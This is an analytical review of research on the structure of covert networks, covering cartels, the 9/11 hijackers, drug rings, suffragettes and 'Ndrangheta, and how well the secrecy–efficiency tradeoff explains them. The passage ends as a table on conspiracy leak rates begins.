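A network diagram also leaves out how people communicate. Pressey and colleagues point out that Baker and Faulkner's categories would treat a cartel that meets in one room as the same network as one whose members all telephone one another. They propose distinguishing "shadow" networks from "dark" ones. A shadow network tries to stay secret but runs much like an ordinary business project, with group meetings and minutes. In a dark network, members talk in pairs and write little down. Pressey and colleagues illustrate the difference with four cartels that the European Commission investigated.

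| Cartel | Years | Firms | Main form of contact | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat glass | 2003–2005 | 4 | Group meetings | Customers complained about parallel price rises |
| Choline chloride, a feed additive | 1992–1998 | 6, then 3 | Group meetings | A quarrel ended the global cartel in 1994, and news of a US investigation ended the European one |
| Butadiene rubber | 1996–2002 | 6 | Talks in pairs | Bayer, a member, confessed |
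| Vitamins | 1989–1999 | 13 | Group meetings until 1997, then talks in pairs | Rhône-Poulenc, a member, confessed during a US investigation |

The glass manufacturers left investigators minutes, emails, notebooks and expense claims, while the rubber manufacturers left little beyond some handwritten notes. The Commission observed that when one firm described a private conversation, only the other party to it could directly confirm the account. Talking in pairs thus limited what investigators could learn about the cartel, but it didn't prevent them from discovering it, and the Commission fined five of the six firms a total of €519 million.

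For the vitamin cartel's first eight years or so, managers at four levels met regularly to set quotas and prices, using an annual budget modelled on a single company's. After learning of the US investigation, the members stopped meeting as a group and dealt with each other individually, mostly through Roche, the largest producer. That is close to the switch from a fully linked network to a star in the model of Lindelauf and colleagues.

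Pressey and colleagues propose that cartels last longer when their members communicate in pairs, but their four cases do not support this well. The vitamin cartel survived for about eight years with group meetings and only about 18 months after it abandoned them. This comparison isn't a fair test either, because the authorities were already investigating when the cartel made the change. Pressey and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, and a test of the proposal would need many more.

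The global choline chloride cartel broke up before any authority intervened. Its members accused one another of ignoring the agreed prices and volumes, and at the last meeting one firm presented slides comparing the original aims with the disappointing results. Three European firms kept meeting about every three months. Poor coordination can therefore end a cartel even when its secrecy holds, so a short life is not by itself a sign of poor security.

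### How leniency programmes create informants

Bayer and Rhône-Poulenc confessed because competition authorities reward firms that do. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape the fine entirely, and firms that cooperate later may get a reduction. The electrical conspirators had no such offer because the US Department of Justice didn't introduce its first leniency programme until 1978.

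Suppose two firms each expect another €20 million in profit if their cartel continues, but each also faces a 15% chance of a €100 million fine. Without leniency, confessing guarantees the fine, so neither firm has a reason to confess. With leniency, the first to confess pays nothing but gives up the profit. If both stay silent, each can expect 20 − 15 = €5 million, so two firms that trust each other can keep the cartel going. But if one firm expects the other to confess, it does better to confess first, because staying silent would mean paying €100 million.

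Now suppose the authorities open an investigation and the chance of a fine rises to 25%. Silence is then worth 20 − 25 = −€5 million, and each firm should confess even if it trusts the other completely. A fall in the cartel's profits would have the same effect. Leniency therefore makes a cartel depend on each member's beliefs about the others, especially once an investigation has started or the agreement is no longer profitable.

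The sums in the real cases were larger. Pressey and colleagues report that Bayer received full immunity in the rubber case, while Eni, another cartel member, had to pay €272 million. In the vitamin case, Roche's fine was €462 million, and Aventis, which Rhône-Poulenc had become part of, paid about €5 million.

This kind of exposure depends little on network density. Bayer needed to know only enough about the rubber cartel to report it, and members know that much even in a network made up entirely of private conversations.

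### How often do authorities catch cartels?

*Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of a Swiss bidding cartel, cites several estimates that put the chance of detection and conviction at around 10–20% a year. At a constant 10% a year, 35% of cartels would go uncaught for ten years, and at 20%, 11% would. Bidding cartels commonly raise prices by 15–30%, so the risk may seem worth taking to many firms.

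Economists usually derive such rates from how long discovered cartels had lasted before someone found them, which leaves out cartels that were never discovered. Police files on criminal networks have the same problem. If half of all cartels were of a kind that nobody ever discovers, a rate of 15% among the rest would mean only 7.5% of all cartels were caught in the first year. The published range is better read as the risk for cartels that authorities can catch, and the risk for all cartels is probably lower.

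Pressey and colleagues cite a review of cartels from 1880 to 1997, by the economists Levenstein and Suslow, which found that cartels with more members tended to end sooner. They also cite earlier work suggesting that cartels form most readily in industries with few sellers and often have ten members or fewer. Disagreements also become more likely as a cartel grows, so the shorter lives of large cartels don't show that more of their members informed.

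Authorities can also find a cartel without an informant or an intercepted message. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) describes eight firms in the See-Gaster region of Switzerland that met to decide who should win each contract. The others then generally bid at least 2–3% more than the chosen winner. The Swiss competition authority opened its investigation mainly because of a statistical analysis of bids from 2004 to 2010. The models in the previous section don't cover this kind of discovery, because the evidence came from the results of the firms' coordination and not from any tie between them. The analysis led the authority to six of the firms, and the authority added the other two six months later. One of those two had been missed because it had not bid for any of the contracts in the data.

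## How do drug trafficking rings and terrorist cells differ?

Cartel members had to keep exchanging information for as long as they fixed prices, but some covert groups can stay quiet for months. In their 2007 paper, Morselli, Giguère and Petit argued that this difference helps explain why drug traffickers and terrorists organise differently. They compared a Montreal drug importation ring, known from police wiretaps, with the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Valdis Krebs, a business consultant, had mapped from newspaper reports.

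### A map drawn from newspapers

Krebs usually mapped working relationships inside companies, with data from cooperative clients. To map the 19 hijackers for *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (2002), he followed the major American newspapers and used tables in the Sydney Morning Herald and the Washington Post that showed how the men were connected. For several weeks he found a new person or relationship almost every day. Some of the news was wrong, including several stories about a cell in Detroit that proved false within a week.

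He graded each tie by how much time two men had spent together. Living together or attending the same school or training made a strong tie, travelling together or going to the same meetings made a moderate one, and a single payment or an occasional meeting made a weak one.

Krebs began with the ties the men had formed earlier by living and learning together. There were 27 such ties out of a possible 171, a density of 16%. The network's long, thin shape reminded him of a serpent, and many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Krebs gave the average path length as 4.75, which he thought very long for so small a group, and concluded that covert networks trade efficiency for secrecy. He also cited a videotape in which Osama bin Laden said that "those who were trained to fly didn't know the others".

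Krebs's average distance of 4.75 is probably too high. He also listed each hijacker's average distance from the other 18. Those 19 figures average about 3.5, and only two are above 4.75. He may have averaged over routes instead of over pairs of people. People who are far apart are often linked by several equally short routes, so counting every route gives long distances extra weight. Krebs seems to have done this for a wider network of 37 people, where he listed 2,472 shortest routes although there are only 1,332 ordered pairs.

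The average path length would be 6.7 for 19 people in a chain and 1.9 for 19 people in a star. Even at 3.5, the hijackers were therefore fairly spread out, but less so than the published figure suggests.

### Six temporary links

A group this spread out would have had trouble agreeing on a plan. Krebs found that the hijackers had held meetings, including one in Las Vegas, that connected distant parts of the network, and he added six links to represent them. The six links raised density only from 16% to 19%, but by his figures they cut the average path length by more than 40%, from 4.75 to 2.79. The distances he listed for each man give a smaller but still large drop of roughly a quarter, from about 3.5 to 2.6.

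The four pilots' average distance from the other hijackers fell from 3.2 to 2.1, a larger drop than for the other 15 men, whose average fell from 3.6 to 2.8. In *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks*, a revised version of the paper, Krebs noted that the six links put all the pilots in one small clique, which he considered ideal for coordinating the attack. After each meeting, the links went dormant again.

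The hijackers' network therefore had one structure for waiting and another for planning. The scoring model of Lindelauf and colleagues cannot represent this change, because it assumes one permanent structure. If a captured member gives away half of his contacts, the six links lower the hijackers' secrecy score only from 0.87 to 0.86 and raise their information score from 0.28 to 0.38. The links improve the overall score whatever share he gives away, so the model favours keeping them permanently. But it treats quick communication as equally valuable every day. If members need it only a few times a year, keeping a link active the rest of the time adds risk for little benefit.

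Dormant links are useful only if people can revive them. Krebs attributed the hijackers' ability to do so to old ties of kinship, school and training in Afghanistan, which they did not need to maintain by constant contact. People who had met only recently might have needed to meet more often to learn whether they could trust one another. Because many of the ties were years old, the network's serpent shape may partly reflect who had happened to live or train together, which weakens the idea that the hijackers chose it for security.

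Krebs argued that a covert network may be most vulnerable to discovery when it is active. Observers have fewer chances to notice links that members seldom use, but a meeting leaves travel records and possible witnesses, and it can expose several members at once. In the 9/11 plot, those members included the pilots, whose loss would have hurt the plot most. Krebs thought it risky for a covert network to concentrate rare skills and many ties in the same few people.

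Krebs's argument is plausible, but this case doesn't test it. The authorities did not uncover the plot at any of these meetings, and Krebs learned of them from investigations after the attack. To show that active periods are more dangerous, he would have needed to know when many different plots were discovered and roughly how much their members were communicating at the time.

### The Montreal ring

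The drug ring, which imported hashish and cocaine, is known to researchers as the Caviar network, after the police operation Project Caviar. Police intercepted its communications for two years. *Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes how police seized 11 shipments during that time but arrested nobody until the final phase. The ring's members therefore kept working and talking while police listened.

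Morselli and Giguère (2006), in *Legitimate Strengths in Criminal Networks*, counted 82 traffickers in a drug ring who planned, coordinated or carried out the movement of drugs. Another 28 participants were professionals and business owners who contributed money, equipment, contacts or legitimate companies as cover. Most of these 28 had minor roles, but a few recruited new people and directed relationships between others. Prosecutors charged only 22 of the 110 participants, including six of the 28, and the study relied mainly on evidence from their trials.

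Morselli, Giguère and Petit compared the overall shape of the two networks and used degree and betweenness to find their most central members. The Caviar network had a small core of people who handled much of the communication, with many others attached around them. The hijackers had no comparable core. Morselli (2009) included the comparison as a chapter in *Inside Criminal Networks*, with the part on structure headed "Snakes and Clusters".

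A network with a core works like the five-person star from earlier, but with several people sharing Ana's position.

| | The hijackers | The Caviar network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One coordinated attack | Repeated drug imports |
| People mapped | 19, or 37 with accomplices | 110 |
| Main source | Newspaper reports after the attack | Communications that police intercepted |
| What counts as a tie | Living, training, travelling or meeting together | Communicating with each other |
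| Overall shape | A long chain with few ties | A core with others around it |
| Outcome | The attack took place | Police seized drugs and later made arrests |

### How time-to-task could produce the difference

Morselli, Giguère and Petit attributed the contrast to time-to-task, which is short for traffickers arranging one shipment after another and long for a cell preparing a single attack. To use invented numbers, suppose a message takes three days to cross each tie. A decision takes 12 days in a loosely connected group, where the message must cross four ties, and six days in a closely connected group, where it must cross two. But the extra contact raises the chance of discovery from 1% to 3% a month. A terrorist cell is planning a single attack 18 months away, while a drug ring completes one deal per decision over the same period, until someone discovers it.

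| | Loosely connected | Closely connected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one decision | 12 days | 6 days |
| Chance of discovery each month | 1% | 3% |
| Cell's chance of reaching the attack undiscovered | 83% | 58% |
| Deals the ring can expect to complete | 41 | 68 |

The cell should stay loosely connected because it gains little from faster decisions and discovery would ruin its plan. The ring completes more deals when closely connected, although its chance of discovery over the 18 months rises from 17% to 42%.

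But if the traffickers consider discovery as bad as losing the profit from more than about 106 deals, they too should prefer the loose arrangement. A short time-to-task therefore does not by itself make efficiency the better choice. The choice also depends on how severe the punishment is and how much extra contact raises the risk of getting caught.

The ring and the cell in the example also differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The ring acts more often, and it profits from every deal it completes before discovery, whereas a cell that police discover after a year has achieved nothing. Time-to-task describes only the first difference, how often a group acts. A ring that spent 18 months preparing one enormous shipment would face much the same choice as the cell, even though its members wanted money.

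### How the two records differ

The contrast between the two networks may come partly from how researchers learned about them. Suppose police tap only Ana's phone in a group of five where everyone talks to everyone. They will record her four ties and miss the other six, so a fully linked group will look like a star with Ana at its centre. Measured density falls from 1 to 0.4, and measured centralisation rises from 0 to 1. Tapping more phones would fill in missing ties, but people whose phones were never tapped would still look less connected than they were. Morselli himself asks whether central participants are simply the central targets of an investigation.

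Newspaper reports could distort the hijackers' map in the opposite direction. Reporters could learn that two men had shared a flat or attended the same training, but they had no full record of who had called whom, so two hijackers who only telephoned each other might have had no tie on the map. Some of the difference that Morselli, Giguère and Petit found could therefore come from comparing wiretap records, which may exaggerate a core, with newspaper reports, which may miss one.

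The ties also measure different things. Former flatmates can count as tied even if they haven't communicated for years, while a wiretap records a tie only when two people speak. A map that combines two years of calls can make a group look more connected than it was at any one moment. If Ana talks only to Ben in the first year and only to Carla in the second, the combined map shows two ties, though she never had more than one at a time. Krebs kept the hijackers' temporary links separate from their lasting ones, and an equally careful comparison would do the same for the drug ring. Morselli and Petit did divide the Caviar investigation into phases, and found that the network's centralisation and its most important members changed under police pressure.

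### Where the hijackers' network ended

In the first version of his paper, Krebs's results also changed when he added 18 accomplices who had not boarded the planes. Mohamed Atta, whom investigators regarded as the ringleader, had the most ties in this network of 37, but another hijacker, Nawaf Alhazmi, had higher betweenness. Krebs wrote that these measures did not necessarily confirm Atta as leader.

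A few months later, Krebs published the revised version with about 60 people. Atta now ranked first on every measure, and Krebs wrote that the results supported his status as leader. Betweenness centralisation, which measures how far the network depends on one go-between, had risen from 0.30 to 0.57. The network itself had not changed, since the attack was already over, so these large differences make it hard to say how centralised the terrorist side of the comparison was.

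The wider network also looks less like a serpent. Maeno and Ohsawa (2007), in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster*, measured the 37-person version, which they describe as the network that both Krebs and Morselli studied. The average member had 4.6 ties, and many people's contacts also knew one another. Maeno and Ohsawa found tightly knit clusters with bridges between them, but no single centre with a periphery around it. This supports the claim that the network lacked a core like Caviar's, but not the claim that it was sparse everywhere. Krebs also noticed dense ties in the Hamburg cell, which included several of the plotters, and called old, trusted contacts a hidden strength of the network.

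The difference in size also means the two densities can't be compared directly. The hijackers and their accomplices averaged 4.6 ties per person, which gave their network a density of 13%. With the same average, the 110-person Caviar network would have had a density of about 4%.

### Is the difference really about time?

Even with perfect records, this comparison would cover only one drug ring and one terrorist plot. One plot by al Qaeda's core can't represent terrorist cells in general, because even groups that shared its ideology organised their attacks differently. *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (Helfstein and Wright, 2011) distinguishes the organisation's core from groups on its periphery and from sympathisers in the wider movement. Attacks by sympathisers involved just over ten people on average, compared with about 13 for the core and 14 for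 the periphery. The sympathisers' networks were also more closely connected, though this might be partly because small groups tend to have higher density.

Drug trafficking groups may vary too. Manzi and Calderoni object to portraying all of them as profit-seeking, and their simulations included trafficking organisations that put security first.

The two groups in the 2007 comparison differed in much more than timing. Traffickers work for money, so they need suppliers and customers, and they want to be free to spend what they earn. The hijackers expected to die, so later punishment could not deter them, and discovery mattered to them mainly because it could stop the attack. According to Krebs, they also had very little contact with people outside the plot. Shared beliefs may have helped them stay loyal through long silences, whereas a trafficker who heard nothing for months might have found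 another partner. Any of these differences could have made the hijackers' network sparser, even if time-to-task had no effect.

Police also treated the two groups differently. They seized the drug ring's shipments while recording its conversations, and each loss would have given its members something urgent to discuss. Some of the communication in the wiretaps may therefore have been a response to the seizures rather than contact the business ordinarily required.

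To isolate the effect of time-to-task, a researcher would need to compare groups that share a motive but act at different intervals. For example, the researcher could compare thieves who steal every week with thieves preparing one large robbery, and militants who attack every few days with militants who spend a year on one plot. If timing matters, the group that acts more often should communicate more in both comparisons. Later researchers have examined more networks but have mostly sorted them into profit-driven and ideological groups, which does not separate the effects of motive and timing.

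## Does the theory hold when more networks are examined?

To test the contrast between drug rings and terrorist cells on more cases, Diviák and the sociologists Dijkstra and Snijders gathered as many criminal networks as they could find whose data were open to reanalysis and whose ties clearly represented communication or cooperation. Eleven were profit-driven networks that trafficked drugs or people or illegally resold vehicles, and nine were terrorist networks, which they classed as ideological. The networks ranged from 17 to 86 members.

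### Four predictions and one success

If traffickers favour efficiency and terrorists favour security, profit-driven networks should be denser and more centralised than ideological ones. Diviák and his colleagues added two predictions that the theory implies but doesn't state. Profit-driven networks should have more closure, meaning that two people who share a contact also deal with each other. The tie that completes such a triangle speeds up communication, but the group could manage without it. Ideological networks should have more brokerage, with more people whose contacts don't deal with one another.

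Because the networks differed in size, the researchers used average degree to measure density. They measured centralisation as the standard deviation of members' degrees divided by the average degree. They measured closure as the share of possible triangles that were complete, minus the network's density, since a random network would complete about that share by chance. They measured brokerage using constraint, which is high when a person's contacts also deal with one another, so a high score indicates little brokerage.

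| Average across networks | Profit-driven | Ideological | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties per member | 3.2 | 5.9 | Profit-driven higher | The reverse |
| Spread of ties, relative to the average | 1.07 | 0.86 | Profit-driven higher | As predicted |
| Closure beyond chance | 0.14 | 0.23 | Profit-driven higher | The reverse |
| Constraint | 0.43 | 0.44 | Profit-driven higher | No clear difference |

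Only the prediction about centralisation held. Randomly shuffling the labels "profit-driven" and "ideological" among the twenty networks would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time. That is weaker support than it sounds, because with four independent predictions there is a 19% chance that at least one will pass a 5% test by luck. The centralisation measure also tends to give higher scores to networks with fewer ties. If ties fell at random, a network with 3.2 ties per member would score roughly 0.5, and one with 5.9 would score roughly 0.4. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how few ties the profit-driven networks had rather than how much they relied on central figures.

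The reversed result for density also depends on how density is measured. The ideological networks averaged 50 members and the profit-driven ones 31, so each member of an ideological network had more people to deal with. On the ordinary measure of density, the median is about 0.12 for the profit-driven networks and 0.11 for the ideological ones. The profit-driven networks were not clearly denser by either measure.

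The ideological networks also differed greatly from one another. Members of al-Qaeda's network before the war on terror averaged 11 ties, while members of Islamic State's European branch averaged 2.5, a lower average than in all but one of the profit-driven networks. Diviák also cites a 2019 study by Ünal that compared five drug networks in Turkey with five involved in both drugs and terrorism and found no systematic differences in structure.

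These were the networks available, so the results describe only this set, not covert networks in general. The test sorted networks by motive rather than time-to-task, so it is stronger evidence against sorting by motive than against the idea that people who act often need frequent contact. Diviák and his colleagues conclude that members of criminal networks may well face the tradeoff, but that it doesn't separate these two types of network.

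### Why did these people work together?

Measures of a whole network can't show how its structure formed. One person may have many ties because everyone sought him out, or because people with a shared contact tended to team up and he was in several of the resulting triangles. Diviák and his colleagues used an exponential random graph model to separate these explanations.

The researcher chooses a few small patterns, such as triangles, people with many ties, or pairs who were already friends. A computer then gives each pattern a weight and generates artificial networks, adjusting the weights until these networks contain, on average, as many of each pattern as the real one. A positive weight for triangles means the real network has more of them than the other patterns alone would produce.

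Diviák used this method on the Czech methanol affair, in which a group sold spirits mixed with poisonous methanol. Court records show 32 people who knowingly took part and 52 working ties between them, a density of 0.11. On average, two people were about three ties apart. Only two people made the mixture, and neither was especially central. The network had two halves joined by a single tie, between men who knew each other from earlier business. Without that tie, the poisoned spirits could not have reached the second half.

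Earlier acquaintance had the clearest effect. If two people were already relatives, friends, colleagues or business partners, the odds that they worked together in the scheme were about five times as high, other things being equal. That would raise a 10% chance of working together to about 37%. The estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with a multiple anywhere from about two to twelve. It may also be too high, because the evidence for both the earlier relationships and the work on the scheme came from the same court files. If witnesses talked at length about two people, the files would be more likely to mention both their friendship and their dealings.

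Triangles were also more common than the rest of the model would predict, even after accounting for earlier acquaintance. Members tended not to accumulate many ties, and experience in legitimate business had no detectable effect on who worked with whom. Diviák found no clear evidence that members either sought or avoided positions as brokers. The diagram shows an obvious bridge between the two halves, but one bridge isn't enough to establish a general tendency.

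The models for the larger set gave similar results for both types of network. Members formed few ties, closed triangles and avoided concentrating ties on a few people. A tendency towards brokerage appeared only in the profit-driven networks, where the theory predicted less of it. But each model assumed that all networks of one type had the same tendencies, and many networks didn't fit. For example, the model for profit-driven networks overestimated average degree in six of the eleven.

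The prediction about closure may have failed because it rested on a mistaken idea of what makes people safe. Diviák and his colleagues had counted a closed triangle as efficient but insecure, yet closure also lets members watch one another. If closure is a form of security, its greater frequency in terrorist networks fits the theory. But the theory then becomes harder to test, because a researcher could call either a dense or a sparse network secure. *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) traces the disagreement to two different dangers. Sparse ties limit the damage after someone is caught, while dense ties may make it less likely that anyone is caught. A testable prediction therefore has to specify which danger matters more to the group.

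### Are covert networks small worlds?

Researchers also disagree about closed triangles in larger networks. In a small-world network, people's contacts tend to know one another, but a message can still reach almost anyone in a few steps. In *The Topology of Dark Networks*, Xu and Chen (2008) found this combination in a global jihadist network of 366 people, two networks of offenders in Tucson and a set of terrorist websites. The jihadists were 4.2 ties apart on average, and only 2.5 from Osama bin Laden.

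*Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* argues the opposite, that covert networks are generally not small worlds. It uses the secrecy and information scores of Lindelauf and colleagues, and supports the argument with data on the Bali bombing and a heroin network in New York.

The theoretical part of this argument leaves out trust. In the scoring model, the third tie in a triangle adds risk and shortens the distance between only one pair of people, so it often isn't worth having. If that tie also helped members watch one another, the best networks might contain many more triangles.

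The Tucson data have the opposite problem. Xu and Chen linked people who had committed a crime together, so one crime by five people creates ten ties and ten triangles, even if some of the five barely knew one another. This could produce tight clusters even if offenders did not generally work with friends of friends. Xu and Chen checked their results by adding or removing up to 10% of ties, but random changes on that scale would leave most of these clusters in place. The jihadist network is better evidence because its ties came from relationships such as kinship and friendship. Its clustering was also far above chance.

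A small world is also harder to recognise in a small, dense network than among hundreds of people with a few ties each. Diviák's data include a network of 17 people from Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the Bali bombing. They averaged 7.4 ties each, almost half the possible number, so the paths between them would have been short however they arranged their ties. The evidence for tight clusters is fairly good, since closure exceeded chance in all twenty of Diviák's networks, though only barely in some. It is less clear whether covert networks also have unusually short paths.

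### Do networks become sparser when secrecy matters more?

When researchers compare different groups, something other than secrecy may explain the differences. Crossley and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following one movement, the British suffragettes, who campaigned for women's right to vote. Suffragettes had broken the law for years, but they tried to hide who had done it only in 1913 and 1914. The researchers used a Home Office list of 1,992 court appearances by 1,214 people between 1906 and 1914.

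The suffragettes' network became less dense and less centralised as it became more covert, as the tradeoff predicts. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the cause and the opponent stayed the same. But the network was drawn from a court list, which shows who was caught. The suffragettes had moved from public demonstrations, which can bring dozens of people before a court together, to secret attacks on buildings, which may bring only two or three. The recorded network could therefore have become sparser even if the activists had as many friends in the movement as before.

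How centralised a network appears also depends on the type of tie being studied. Crossley and colleagues note that most of the suffragettes' money passed through the headquarters of their main organisation, while face-to-face contact between ordinary activists seems to have been much less centralised. A researcher who had only the accounts would therefore have described a more centralised network than a researcher who had only the activists' diaries.

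Terrorist networks seem to change in the other direction before an attack. *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* (McMillan, Felmlee and Braines, 2019) followed the networks behind eleven Islamist attacks. Members became better connected as the attack approached, and those who already had many ties gained more. Krebs's map of the hijackers' planning meetings fits this pattern.

The timing is uncertain, however, because the data recorded ties by year, so McMillan and colleagues couldn't tell whether a tie in the year of the attack had formed before or after it. Investigators also work backwards from an attack and may learn more about the months just before it than about earlier years. DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks*, a summary from the research programme behind the study, reports that connectivity fell after the attacks as law enforcement disrupted the groups. It also says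 that the data collection methods may have biased the results.

In *Covert or Convenient?*, Helfstein and Wright (2011) studied six attack networks as they developed. They found no support for the view that terrorists keep their ties to a minimum, or for the view that a few people hold a very large share of the ties. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the growth of central figures that McMillan and colleagues observed, since someone can gain ties without coming to dominate the network.

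Diviák suggests that the tradeoff may explain changes within a group over time more than differences between types of group, with members seeking safety when they feel threatened and efficiency when they see an opportunity. The suffragettes and the attack networks both fit this idea. But it could explain almost any change in a network unless researchers measure the threat separately from the change. If police pressure and the need to coordinate both rise before an attack, the theory doesn't predict whether contact between members should increase or decrease.

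### Did secure cells succeed more often?

If secure networks are harder to stop, their plans should succeed more often. In their study of al-Qaeda, Helfstein and Wright examined 23 attacks and attempted attacks between 1993 and 2003. They counted an attack as successful if the attackers reached the target and caused casualties.

| Link to al-Qaeda | Attacks | Successful | Average density |
|---|---|---|---|
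| Leadership involved | 12 | 6 (50%) | 42% |
| Looser ties, such as affiliated groups | 9 | 6 (67%) | 48% |
| Sympathisers with no connection | 2 | 2 (100%) | 73% |

The cells tied to the leadership were the sparsest and succeeded least often. This is weak evidence against the idea that sparse networks are secure, because the sympathisers account for only two attacks. If their true success rate had also been 50%, both would still have succeeded a quarter of the time. The sympathisers' high average density comes from one fully linked cell, while the other had a density of 45%, close to the average for the leadership's cells. The list also leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001, which would raise the leadership's record to seven successes out of thirteen.

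Density hardly differed between successful and failed attacks across the whole set. In the figures that Helfstein and Wright list for each attack, the median density was 42% for successes and 44% for failures. Any benefit from a sparse network was either too small to show up here or hidden by other differences between the plots.

Helfstein and Wright attribute the leadership's lower success rate to its more ambitious plans, harder targets and the close attention of intelligence agencies. Harder targets probably don't explain much, because the leadership's cells succeeded in half of their attacks on military, police or diplomatic targets (two of four) and half of their attacks on other targets (four of eight). The agencies' attention is a more plausible explanation, because they were already looking for people connected to bin Laden and had less reason to notice a few unknown sympathisers.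 In that case, a member's tie to a famous organisation could be more dangerous than several ties to friends. The sample may also overstate the sympathisers' success rate, since a plot by unknown people that quietly failed was less likely to enter a database about al-Qaeda.

Success rates are also a poor measure of harm. Attacks tied to the leadership killed or injured an average of 452 people, compared with 13 for the sympathisers' attacks, although one bombing in Kenya accounts for most of the higher figure.

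### Or do people simply work with those they trust?

The sociologist Bonnie Erickson offered a different explanation in *Secret Societies and Social Structure* (1981). Someone planning a crime can't advertise for partners or sue one who cheats, and a bad choice may lead to prison, so it makes sense to approach people they already trust. Friends and relatives usually know one another too, so the new group starts with tight clusters and a few links between them. The group takes its shape from the family, school, workplace or mosque where its members met, without anyone having to weigh efficiency against security.

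This explains several results that fit the tradeoff poorly. Terrorist networks can have so many closed triangles, even though their members supposedly put security first, for this reason. It also explains the fully linked cell of sympathisers, since Helfstein and Wright say that such cells usually begin as groups of friends or acquaintances. In the methanol case, old acquaintance was the strongest influence detected in the model, and an old business relationship joined the two halves of the network.

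The jihadist network that Xu and Chen studied also supports this, since only 22.6% of its ties formed between people who had already joined. Xu and Chen also tried to reproduce the Tucson and jihadist networks by simulating people who joined one at a time, favoured well-connected members and met others through shared contacts. The simulated clustering never rose above 0.24, while the real figures were between 0.55 and 0.68. They suspected that recruitment explained the gap, because a recruit who enters a small group soon gets to know most of its members. Erickson's explanation is slightly different, because the recruits know one another beforehand, but neither explanation requires anyone to plan the structure.

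A defender of the tradeoff could reply that choosing trusted partners is a way to stay safe. That is reasonable, but the two explanations are then hard to separate unless their predictions differ. If old relationships determine the structure, a secret group should look much like a lawful group that the same people might have formed. If members also balance efficiency against security, they should avoid some useful old ties because of the risk, and use fewer old ties as the danger grows.

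To check this, a researcher would need to know about friends and relatives whom members could have involved but didn't. Most police files leave these people out. Suppose a smuggler has ten trusted cousins and works with four. If the other six had nothing to offer, trust and usefulness explain the choice. If they had boats and warehouses but the police were already watching them, concern about exposure is a better explanation. A sudden change in risk, such as a new wiretapping law, would also help, because it can change whom people call within weeks without changing who grew up together. The suffragettes come closest to such a test, and the results favour the tradeoff, subject to the doubts about the court list.

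The methanol case doesn't settle the question. The triangles that remained after the model accounted for old acquaintance could have come from members introducing one another, which is also a form of trust. Members' reluctance to form many ties may reflect caution, or it may reflect limited time for contacts, which people in lawful organisations also face. Comparing covert groups with similar lawful ones would show how much of this reluctance comes from the need to hide.

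### Can a model find the ties that people avoided?

In *Zero-Inflated Stochastic Block Modeling of Efficiency-Security Tradeoffs in Weighted Criminal Networks*, Lu, Durante and Friel (2024) tried to measure the two sides of the tradeoff separately. They used records of 'Ndrangheta meetings, or summits, from six years of police monitoring around Milan. They counted how many summits each pair of people had attended together, whereas earlier analyses recorded only whether the pair had ever attended the same one.

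Their model sorts members into groups with similar patterns of contact, then looks at the pairs within each group and between each two groups. The number of summits that pairs share indicates the strength of their ties, which the model treats as efficiency. The model also asks whether more pairs than expected share no summits at all, and treats the excess as a sign of security. If pairs whose contact is not hidden share λ summits on average, and a proportion π of pairs hide or avoid contact, then

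share of pairs with no summit in common = π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)

If λ is 2, about 14% of pairs would have no summit in common by chance alone. If the actual share is 60%, the model's estimate of π is about 54%.

Lu and colleagues found that more pairs than expected near the core of the organisation never appeared together, but those who did meet tended to meet often. This pattern resembles the graphite electrode cartel, whose chief executives met one another but kept away from the crowded monitoring meetings. A simple count of ties can therefore mislead, because core members who have few ties but use them heavily may be coordinating efficiently while limiting how many people each can expose.

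The model doesn't measure motive, however, and missing contact has other explanations. It assumes that all pairs in the same block have the same underlying rate of contact. If half the pairs averaged 3.8 shared summits and the other half 0.2, the overall average would still be 2, but about 42% of pairs would share none, even if nobody was hiding anything. The 'Ndrangheta is organised into territorial units built around families, so two bosses might never meet because they run different towns.

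Lu and colleagues argue that gaps in police monitoring wouldn't produce such a systematic pattern. But if police missed one summit of fifteen senior members, they could fail to record up to 105 ties, all near the core. Records of how these bosses kept in touch between summits would help separate the explanations. Two bosses who never met but exchanged messages through a trusted relative were probably being careful, while two who had no business together may have had no reason to meet.

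## Does growth bring more informants and earlier exposure?

Two crime bosses who avoid each other limit what either could tell the police about the other, but they have much less control over how many other people know enough to inform. If any member might talk, a larger network should be easier to discover, regardless of how its members are connected.

If each member independently has a 1% chance of informing in a given year, instead of the 2% assumed earlier, the chance that at least one informs that year is 9.6% for a group of 10, 39.5% for 50 and 86.6% for 200. On average, the first informant would appear after about ten years in a group that stayed at 10 members, and after little more than one year in a group of 200.

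The result changes if members don't decide independently. Suppose they inform only after a shock, such as a killing, that happens in one year out of ten, and that each member then has a 10% chance of informing. Each member's average chance of informing is still 1% a year, but the group's yearly chance of having an informant is now 6.5% with 10 members and about 10% with either 50 or 200. Once a group is large enough that somebody will almost certainly inform after a shock, further growth barely raises the risk.

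Each member's 1% chance of informing may also change as the group grows. A group of 200 would be as safe as a group of 10 if each member were one-twentieth as likely to inform. Much of the disagreement about size is over whether growth raises or lowers this chance.

### A leak rate from exposed conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the rate from real cases. He wanted to show that supposed hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have needed too many people to stay secret. If p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, all N people keep quiet for that year with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes used the remaining probability, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, as the average number of leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is then

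L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three American scandals: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. To do this, he assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was.

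| | People counted | Years until exposure | Each person's yearly chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
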